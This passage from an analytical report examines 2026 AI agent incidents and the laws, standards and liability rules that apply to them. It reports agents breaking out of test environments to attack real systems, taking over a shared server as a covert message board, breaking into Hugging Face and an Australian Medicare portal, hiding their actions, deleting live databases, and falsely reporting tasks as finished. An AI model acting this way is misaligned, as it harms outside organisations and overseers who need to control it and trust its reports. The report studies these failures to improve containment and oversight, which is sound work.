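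Anthropic says either company could have tested every possible path to the internet before the run, watched the logs during it, or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. It says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule for a company that hires a contractor, because it removes the temptation to wait for the contractor to act. Anthropic had supplied a model without its usual safeguards, so it had reason to verify the containment itself.

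Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's side. Its engineers chose a company name that they believed was fictional. They usually check that such names are not in use, but the initial review missed a little-known real domain. The models also had internet access. Their instructions included the target's internal addresses, and in most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they attacked the real domain.

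Disconnecting the models from the internet or using an unused domain name would have prevented the attack on that domain. Only disconnecting them would have protected everyone else. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the model failed to reach its fictional target, then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which can involve thousands of simulations. That schedule could explain why nobody read the logs closely. It is less likely to explain the choice of name, which Irregular's engineers made when they built the test. Irregular does not claim that the schedule caused either mistake.

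Irregular's account conflicts with Anthropic's on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular says the issue came from a single scenario and that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue. Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. Irregular may mean that the cases at its other customers all came from that scenario. If so, a better check on names would deal with those cases but not with Anthropic's other two.

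In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stresses that this incident was not a "sandbox escape". The distinction is fair, because the agents in the Hugging Face breach had to exploit unknown flaws to get out, but it makes the human error more important.

Fortune (2026) also attributes the open connection in Meta's test to the contractor, Irregular. That explains how the model got online, but not who at Meta decided which safeguards to remove or who checked Irregular's work. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorises reduced safeguards for tests.

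Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* names Google as another customer of Irregular. Google disclosed its own test incident in September, after Irregular had published its account, so Irregular's claim about a single underlying issue may not cover Google's case.

When several developers use the same contractor, one mistake can affect them all, but one customer's discovery can also alert the others. Anthropic's review probably led Irregular to notify OpenAI, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says so.

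OpenAI's post also describes a test of its models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On 28 July the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. This single case shows that people can stop a test quickly when monitoring detects a problem, although OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier had already put testers on alert.

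### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government website that summer while doing a routine research task on public medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

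The agent was already doing research on the internet, so the repairs to OpenAI's package server would not have stopped it. OpenAI found the case only because the breach at Hugging Face led it to review earlier runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

| Period | Length | What happened |
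|---|---:|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not documented the access |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had documented it but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email went unnoticed at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Agency staff confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
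| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The news reached the responsible minister's advisers, then the prime minister's office |

The second delay is the hardest to justify. OpenAI may not have known about the access before 12 August, but after that it knew and the Australian government did not. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, so it may have used some of the time to verify the finding. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

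OpenAI emailed its notice to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses. The email made clear that one of OpenAI's models had accessed the server, but the agency's staff checked the weakness as they would for any such report and rated its impact as low.

That rating was reasonable as a measure of damage. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". But a scale that measures only damage doesn't reflect that the case was the first of its kind in Australia. Australia's AI Safety Institute was the body most likely to recognise what was new about the case. It learned of the case nine days after OpenAI's email, when someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted the institute.

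The officials also had their own reasons to control news of the breach. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publicise it without the other's consent. By then the portal had been offline for three days, which weakens the case for a short silence to allow time for repairs.

### Who could stop the work

At OpenAI and in the Australian government, people handled the part of the problem their job covered. Singh describes how this works with agents. A researcher reading a transcript sees odd model behaviour, a security tool flags suspicious use of a credential, and the people running a server see an outage. People can respond correctly to each of these without realising that the same agents caused all three.

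OpenAI needed someone to connect the internet access seen in May with the message board found in June and the takeover found in July, and then decide whether the tests should continue. OpenAI mentions nobody with that job in its account of those weeks. It already had an internal group of safety leaders and a board committee on safety and security, but it does not say that either took part in the decisions of 27 June or 7 July.

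It is also unclear who could have stopped the run in June. The on-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they could have ended the test themselves or who accepted their view. It plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that these powers were not clear enough before.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so a rule like this would probably have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

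False alarms could lead people to stop following the rule. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that existing monitors flag most of the hacking that a test legitimately involves. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 runs, responders would deal with about 100 false alarms for every real one. In a test that should be sealed, an alarm for outside connections would be easier to act on than one for hacking, because the test should produce plenty of hacking but no outside connections.

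Restarting work calls for a separate decision. Singh draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Vaughan described how people repeatedly judged technical problems to be manageable, and how each decision to proceed made the next one easier. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July resemble this pattern, but two decisions are weak evidence of a habit. The leaders of the July response also did not know about the message board, which others had already tolerated.

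Singh recommends that a safety team review the findings of both research and security staff before tests resume. The team could refuse to let them resume and would have to record its reasons. On 7 July, such a team would have had to consider why the agents took over the server, as well as whether the server was working again.

OpenAI's plan also covers who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". The company had known about the Medicare portal for at least two weeks when it published the plan on 26 August. Services Australia received the company's email 15 days later.

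## What laws and standards require for each cause

OpenAI wrote its new rules on alerts and restarts itself, so it can change them. Governments and security groups have also published requirements, and some closely match the failures at PocketOS, Replit and OpenAI. But as of December 2026, nearly all of the closest matches are voluntary. The binding laws cover certain uses of AI or the developers of the largest models, and several of their most relevant duties have not yet taken effect.

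### Guidance for companies that deploy agents

Singapore's framework, first published in January 2026, covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy their agents. It is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent for accountability. Users should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have, and the organisation should record who delegated what. IMDA also advises granting only the minimum access, which applies better to the Kiro outage than the limit on delegated rights. By Amazon's account, the engineer's own permissions were already too broad, so limiting the agent to those permissions would not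 have prevented the outage.

IMDA accepts that existing access systems suit agents poorly. These systems usually set permissions in advance, while an agent may need different ones as its task changes. They also assume that each identity belongs to one person, but an agent may work for several people or start other agents to help it.

IMDA recommends an approval checkpoint before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work. Requests should be short and clear, and organisations should train the people who answer them and audit whether their oversight works. The May update suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Response times would help interpret a high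 approval rate, because a reviewer who spends two seconds on each request is probably not reading it.

The framework also advises customers who depend on a platform's defaults to check whether the supplier offers narrow access keys and logs of the agent's actions. If it doesn't, they can look for another product or give the agent a less sensitive job. This advice would have been useful to PocketOS, which never found out what its token could do. However, IMDA lets each organisation decide how much remaining risk is tolerable, so a manager with a deadline could accept a large risk and still claim to have followed the framework.

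OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The risks include misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, failures that spread from one agent to another, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. The list includes preventive measures and recommends "least agency", or giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. Developers and security teams can use it as a checklist, but OWASP does not check whether they follow it. Because the entries describe technical weaknesses, the list does little to address deadline pressure or managers who dismiss warnings.

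In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. Its aims are to make agents safer, speed up their adoption and secure US dominance in the technology. It does not include a list of steps for deployers.

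NIST's later work is more specific. In October 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al.) set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its identity should be separate from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. The system that decides what an agent may do should be separate from the agent's own decision-making, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

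A temporary token might have expired before the agent at PocketOS found it. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide. A small company that wanted to follow all ten principles would have to work out much of the detail itself.

### US practices for training and testing agents

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices that address many of the mistakes behind the Hugging Face breach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. "Super intelligence" is the term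 that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

Several of the practices correspond to particular failures in 2026:

- Developers should use infrastructure only once where possible and restrict communication between agents. OpenAI's agents shared a package server, which they turned into a message board.
- Developers should limit network access, preferably to a list of approved addresses, and route it through a monitored gateway. Anthropic and Irregular left internet access open without knowing it.
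- Instructions should state the scope of the task and its limits. OpenAI's later experiment suggests that this matters, because a product's harness and instructions greatly reduced attacks outside the test.
- Developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

The agencies also advise on the decision to restart. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a developer should first verify that its controls work, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. The developer should then document the decision and the risk it accepts. Before OpenAI's restart on 7 July, a replay of the June takeover could have confirmed that the old route was closed, but it would not necessarily have exposed the new flaw that agents found within a day. Following the advice to restrict communication between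 agents might have helped more, because it doesn't require developers to know the next flaw in advance.

The practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside is affected. The takeover of OpenAI's package server in June, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, would probably qualify. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

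"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. The deletion at PocketOS would probably meet this part of the definition because nobody asked for it. An attack like EchoLeak would not, because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden text as an instruction.

The agencies accept that an agent may exploit a weakness left by human error, but their definition treats the AI system as the source of the incident. They also ask companies that report voluntarily to focus on what the agent did without authorization and why. A thorough explanation would include the people who chose the set-up and dismissed earlier alerts, but a company could write a long report on the agent and say little about them.

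Singapore's framework came out nine months before the document, although National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. National Law Review also gives a forecast by lawyers that the practices will become a benchmark for what counts as reasonable, but the document itself imposes no duty.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave companies exposed to attacks by agents. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in companies buying more protection. The practices do tell developers to notify affected parties and set up a channel for outside reports, which Hugging Face or Services Australia could have used. But they are written for the organisation running the agent, and a company that has been attacked needs different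 advice, such as how to find and revoke the tokens an agent has stolen.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules depend on what a system is for. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems count as high-risk in fields that include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. The high-risk rules would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not a coding agent that repairs an online shop, even if the coding agent could delete every order.

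For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design for human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act does not limit how many requests one person may have to answer.

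Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Logs kept that long would usually still exist when an outside investigator heard of an incident.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start date is now 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the changes to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

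Article 73 requires reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. It is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but those rules include the classification of systems as high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably apply to few systems before December 2027.

A duty that already covers ordinary deployers became weaker in July. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended article, they must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level. A shop could probably comply by giving its staff a course that doesn't cover access tokens.

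National authorities will enforce the rules on high-risk systems. A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if the company is small or medium-sized. A company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore be fined at most €60,000. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes.

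The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them.

The same guide states that the AI Office can request information, run evaluations, order remedies and impose fines on these developers. It can also add a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, which gives a company a reason to correct the fault quickly. After 219 days at the maximum rate, the daily penalties would total more than a fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover.

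### State laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A California law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. The framework has more force than a voluntary pledge because failing to follow it can violate the law. But each developer writes its own framework and can choose undemanding commitments.

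The California law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to senior management every quarter. Of the binding rules, these provisions come closest to addressing ignored warnings. They would help most when an employee believes that managers have rejected a concern. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue, so a channel for dissent might never have been used.

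California's attorney general enforces the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Such companies may worry more about bad publicity or losing a customer. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no such penalties. The Associated Press and other news organisations reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Auditors could find a problem that managers had missed or ignored. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the company decides what to do about anything the auditors find.

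### Who has to report an incident

Reporting rules differ in what counts as an incident and who must be told about it. The table includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because many agents handle personal data.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days, to a national authority |
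| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model developer | Serious incidents | Without undue delay, to the AI Office |
| California | The frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, to the state's emergency services office; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours, to the state |
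| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Breaches, including accidental loss, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, to a data protection authority |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents often tried to hide their actions during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the breach qualified.

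None of the rules in the table would clearly have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare portal sooner. Nobody was hurt, OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, and a report to Californian or European officials would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. The voluntary US practices do call for notifying the party whose system an agent compromised. A legal duty to notify that party directly, with a deadline that starts when the developer confirms the access, would have applied during the 29 days or more that OpenAI waited.

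### The closest requirement for each cause

| Cause | Closest requirement | Does it bind? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless engineering | NIST's principle of minimal, temporary and revocable access; for personal data, the GDPR's security rules | NIST: no. GDPR: yes | NIST's practical guide is still to come, and the GDPR does not protect other data |
| Missing permission levels | IMDA's advice to limit tools and access, and to weigh how reversible an action is | No | Platforms need not offer narrower rights |
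| Weak approval | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027, for high-risk uses | Most coding agents, and the number of requests per reviewer |
| Commercial pressure | California's duty to publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, for large frontier developers | Launch dates, usage targets and every ordinary deployer |
| Ignored warnings | US practices on verifying containment before a restart | No | Whether staff can stop work against a manager's wishes |

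Of the three causes, commercial pressure is the one that laws and standards address least well. None of the rules covered here prohibits a manager from setting an ambitious launch date, and such a ban would make little sense because most deadlines do no harm. The law can address pressure indirectly by requiring certain precautions whatever the launch date. California makes such precautions compulsory only if the developer has promised them in its own framework.

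There is plenty of good advice on the two technical causes but little binding law. The lack of law is less alarming because a company can follow least privilege voluntarily. But PocketOS's experience suggests that a company also has to know that its token is too broad, and no rule required Railway to make that obvious.

### Models that never reach the market

The EU's duties on general-purpose models apply only to models on the market. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to an internal research model it never released, so the duty to report serious incidents may not have applied, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

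The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers train many versions that they later discard, and applying the full set of legal duties to each one would add work without protecting anybody. Lawmakers could also reasonably assume that a model in a laboratory affects few people outside it.

Agents weaken that assumption. A research model with tools and an internet connection can break into someone else's server before its developer has sold anything. Hugging Face needed to know about the intrusion whether or not European customers could buy the model.

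The gap may be narrower than it looks, for two reasons. OpenAI called the research model the primary driver of the breach, which suggests that other models took part. If one of them was on the EU market, its role might have required a report. A developer can also put a model on the market by building it into a product, without selling it separately. The Act's preamble limits the exception to models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

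California requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments. The law therefore covers unreleased models, but its threshold for a catastrophe is far above the known damage at Hugging Face.

Neither the EU law nor the California law may therefore cover a break-in by an unreleased model that harms one company. The EU law would cover smaller harms but may exclude the model, while the California law includes the model but focuses on much greater harm. The voluntary US practices apply to both training and testing and include incidents with no outside victim, so they would cover the breach if the developer followed them.

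Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring developers to report any case in which their agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not the model has been released. A rule that applied only when a developer deliberately connected a model to the internet would work less well, because Anthropic and Irregular believed their models were offline.

In the United States, state officials have used their general powers to investigate. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. These steps can produce evidence about management decisions that a technical report leaves out, but officials act only after the damage is done, and they may not act after a less famous incident.

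### A small company with a powerful token

The PocketOS case shows how little laws on large developers apply to many everyday failures. PocketOS did not train a model, and rental car bookings are not a high-risk use under the AI Act. Anthropic has duties as a model developer, but they do not cover a token that a customer's customer left in a file. Railway ran an ordinary hosting service, so a law on AI systems barely applied to its deletion command. Four companies contributed to the set-up, and none had a clear AI-specific duty to check the token.

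The US practices do little to fill this gap. They may apply to deployers, but the agencies had highly capable agents on long tasks in mind. A ten-minute repair in staging does not fit that description well, although the agent had enough access to disrupt several businesses.

Older laws also apply. Under the GDPR, any organisation that handles personal data, whatever its size, must protect it in a way that suits the risk. The measures the GDPR suggests include being able to restore access to the data promptly after a technical failure. A company like PocketOS in the EU could therefore have a legal problem with both its token and its lack of a recent separate backup, because its database held customers' bookings. The European Union confirmed in July that data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act.

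The GDPR does not specify which token a company should use, and an authority might not examine the company's security until after a complaint or a breach. The GDPR also does not cover the 48,000 files that the owner of the stock-options project lost, unless some of them contained personal data.

Small deployers would gain more from rules on the platforms they depend on than from an extension of the rules for frontier developers. A car-rental software company, for example, has no use for a catastrophic-risk framework. When Railway made deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, it protected all its customers at once, including those unfamiliar with the principle of least privilege. A rule that hosting companies must offer access tokens with narrow permissions and a period for undoing deletions would reach thousands of small deployers through far fewer suppliers. It would raise the suppliers'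 costs, and customers with a legal reason to erase data immediately would need an exception.

### Whether the rules should bind

Supporters of binding rules argue that such rules reduce the competitive pressure to skip precautions. In the earlier example, a company skipped a $40,000 precaution that would have saved it only $24,000. Voluntary guidance doesn't change that calculation, but a binding rule adds the risk of a penalty. It also keeps a careful company from losing customers to a rival that launches without the precaution.

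The penalty has to be large enough and likely enough to make compliance cheaper than breaking the rule. The company saves $16,000 by skipping the precaution, so if an authority catches one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $160,000. If nobody checks, the rule would penalise the honest companies that follow it and leave the others with the same advantage as before.

Singh notes that OpenAI has backed a provision in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, that would make independent verification mandatory. A developer may want its rivals to bear the same costs, and supporters see this as the provision's benefit. But a large company can also pay for verification more easily than a new competitor can, so OpenAI's support does not prove that the provision is well designed.

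The case for compulsory disclosure is stronger, because voluntary disclosure has left so many causes unexplained. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web. Publishing these records could expose private data or an unrepaired flaw, which is a reason to give the full version to an authority first. If investigators had a legal right of access, they would not have to worry, as METR did, about whether a company will invite them back.

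Opponents worry that lawmakers will make today's weak practices compulsory. For example, a law could require a person to approve every risky command, even though most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous one. Companies that built their procedures around this requirement would have less reason to try something better.

Guidance is easier to correct than law. Singapore's IMDA updated its framework four months after publishing it, and the US agencies expect the details of their practices to keep changing as new technical solutions appear. When the standards arrived late, the EU needed an amending regulation to move its deadlines. But companies can ignore guidance, and nobody has published good evidence of how many follow IMDA's framework.

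Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by requiring a result instead of a method. A law might require a company to be able to restore its customers' data within a day but let it choose the backup system. Results are harder to specify for human oversight. "Effective" approval is a good goal, but an inspector would need something like Anthropic's test with planted commands to check whether a company had achieved it.

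Small firms also object that paperwork costs them more relative to their size. The EU accepted this argument when it softened the AI literacy duty, citing data on the burden for smaller enterprises. Audits, published frameworks and round-the-clock incident teams would also be a heavy burden for a company with ten employees. But an access token with narrow permissions costs almost nothing if the platform offers one, and a separate backup usually costs little compared with losing a customer database.

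Company size is therefore a poor basis for deciding who needs a backup, though it is reasonable for deciding who needs an outside auditor. Binding rules look most justified for prompt notice to victims and basic protections on hosting platforms, where the benefits are clear and the methods have long been in use. They are harder to justify for detailed approval procedures, because researchers are still finding out which ones work.

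## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm

A company that no AI law covers may still have to pay for the damage its agent causes. Negligence law applies to almost everyone, from a developer that trains models to a shop that uses one. Product liability law applies to companies that supply defective products, and a growing number of countries count software as a product. Under either kind of law, a court usually decides only after harm has occurred and someone has sued.

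California's negligence rule is typical. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves, except for any part of an injury caused by the victim's own carelessness.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in negligence normally has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a customer of the invented shop sues over the orders the agent erased.

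Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. The shop owes its customers some care because they pay it for a service. The hosting company has a contract with the shop but has never dealt with the shop's customers, and the model developer may have dealt with neither the shop nor its customers. Courts readily find a duty to strangers when careless conduct could injure them or damage their property, and much less readily when the only likely loss is money.

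In negligence, breach means failing to take reasonable care. An agent is not a legal person and cannot itself be negligent, so a court looks at what the companies involved did. Each company can name a precaution that another left out. A court could ask what each could have done with the parts of the system it controlled, but the harmed customer would need evidence from inside each company.

To prove causation, a claimant usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the breach. This is difficult when an agent is unpredictable. Suppose the shop's agent had a 10 per cent chance of wiping the orders, and a clear written warning would have cut that to 6 per cent. If the agent then wipes the orders, the chance that the warning would have saved them is (10 − 6)/10, or 40 per cent, assuming that warnings never backfire. The customer therefore loses, as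 does every other customer in the same position, even though the missing warning accounts for four in ten of the losses. If the warning had cut the risk to 4 per cent, the figure would be 60 per cent and the customer would win. A claim based on a missing technical barrier is easier to prove, because a token without production rights would have blocked the command every time.

Damage means a loss that the law compensates. An agent that deletes a database often injures nobody and breaks nothing physical. Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and countries differ on whether lost data counts as damaged property. The customer could probably get a refund from the shop under their contract, but would be much less likely to recover money from the hosting company.

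### The Hand formula

Arguments about careless engineering mostly concern breach. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Under this test, omitting a precaution is careless if

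B < P × L

Suppose an engineer could narrow an access token's permissions in one hour, which would cost the company $150. If nobody does it, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an agent will use the token to cause a $500,000 loss. The expected loss (P × L) is $500, which is more than the cost of the fix, so leaving the token as it is would be careless.

This assumes that narrowing the token removes the whole risk. If it removed only a quarter, the benefit would be $125, and the company could reasonably skip the work. The precaution is worth $150 only if it removes at least 30 per cent of the risk.

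L includes everyone's losses, not only the company's share. A company that expects to bear a quarter of the loss would gain only $125 from spending $150, so it leaves the token as it is. A court that applies the formula would call this careless and could make the company pay for the rest of the loss, which gives the next company a reason to spend the $150.

The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows P. If the chance were 0.02 per cent instead of 0.1, P × L would be $100 and the same engineer would have acted reasonably. Public incident counts can't be used to estimate P, because they leave out the broad tokens that never caused trouble. Hand accepted in later cases that courts can rarely put figures on these quantities. American judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them the formula, which in practice mostly helps people organise their arguments.

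The answer also depends on which precaution the claimant proposes. Suppose a company has 200 tokens. Only 20 of them can reach production, and each of those carries the $500 risk. Narrowing all 200 would cost $30,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000, so it isn't required. But an engineer could spend five minutes checking each token, at a total cost of $2,500, and narrow the 20 dangerous ones for another $3,000. Skipping that would be careless, because the $5,500 total is less than the expected loss.

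Others object to the formula on moral grounds, because the company saves B while strangers may suffer much of L. If the precaution cost $600, the formula would let the company skip it and expose other people to an expected loss of $500. In *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid thought that courts should consider how likely an injury was and how serious it might be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. The cricket club still won, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small.

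Professional custom is another guide to what counts as reasonable. A company that takes fewer precautions than its competitors is in a weak position. Taking the same ones helps its defence but may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have known about if they had had working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, a company could not end a case by showing that its competitors also leave tokens in readable files.

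Courts have traditionally given custom more weight when judging doctors, who have a recognised body of professional practice. Programmers have no equivalent, so a claimant would probably rely on published standards, which can matter in court even when they are voluntary.

### Whether published incidents make such failures foreseeable

A company is normally liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue that deployers can now foresee unauthorised and irreversible actions because so many have become public. They add that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. On this view, a deployer who knows that agents are unpredictable can't escape liability because a particular action was surprising. Blycha and colleagues have a stake in the argument because they propose a system for registering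 agents and limiting their authority, but they base it on established cases in several countries.

The argument is persuasive for deletions but harder to apply to novel incidents, where the result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. California's attorney general says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI called the attack the result of a rare and unexpected combination of events. Both descriptions could be accurate, since it was easy to imagine an agent escaping from a test but not hundreds of agents cooperating through a package server.

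What a company should have foreseen also depends on its position and the date:

- Model developers see their own agents' failures long before the public does. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew things about their agents that no outsider could have known.
- Platform providers learn from their customers' accidents. After April 2026 a hosting company could hardly claim that it had never considered an agent sending a deletion command.
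- Deployers have had public warnings since at least July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted a live database. But PocketOS believed that its token only managed domains, so a court would also have to ask whether it should have checked.
- Users may know only what the product tells them. A programmer who sees a promise of guardrails has some reason to rely on it.

The legal test is what a reasonable business in the deployer's position ought to have known, so a small shop can't escape liability just because it didn't follow the news. It would not have to follow the technical literature as closely as a bank would, but some findings are becoming hard for anyone to ignore. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues published in February 2026, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. A deployer who relies on an agent's report that it has made a backup is now taking a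 known risk.

Even a foreseeable harm does not prove carelessness. The claimant still has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company left out.

### Product liability and the new EU rules

Unlike negligence, which concerns a company's conduct, product liability concerns the product. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) explains that the claimant does not have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

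The directive covers software however the customer receives it, including through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). It treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for it. Courts may consider a product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if its own update, or the lack of a safety update, caused the defect.

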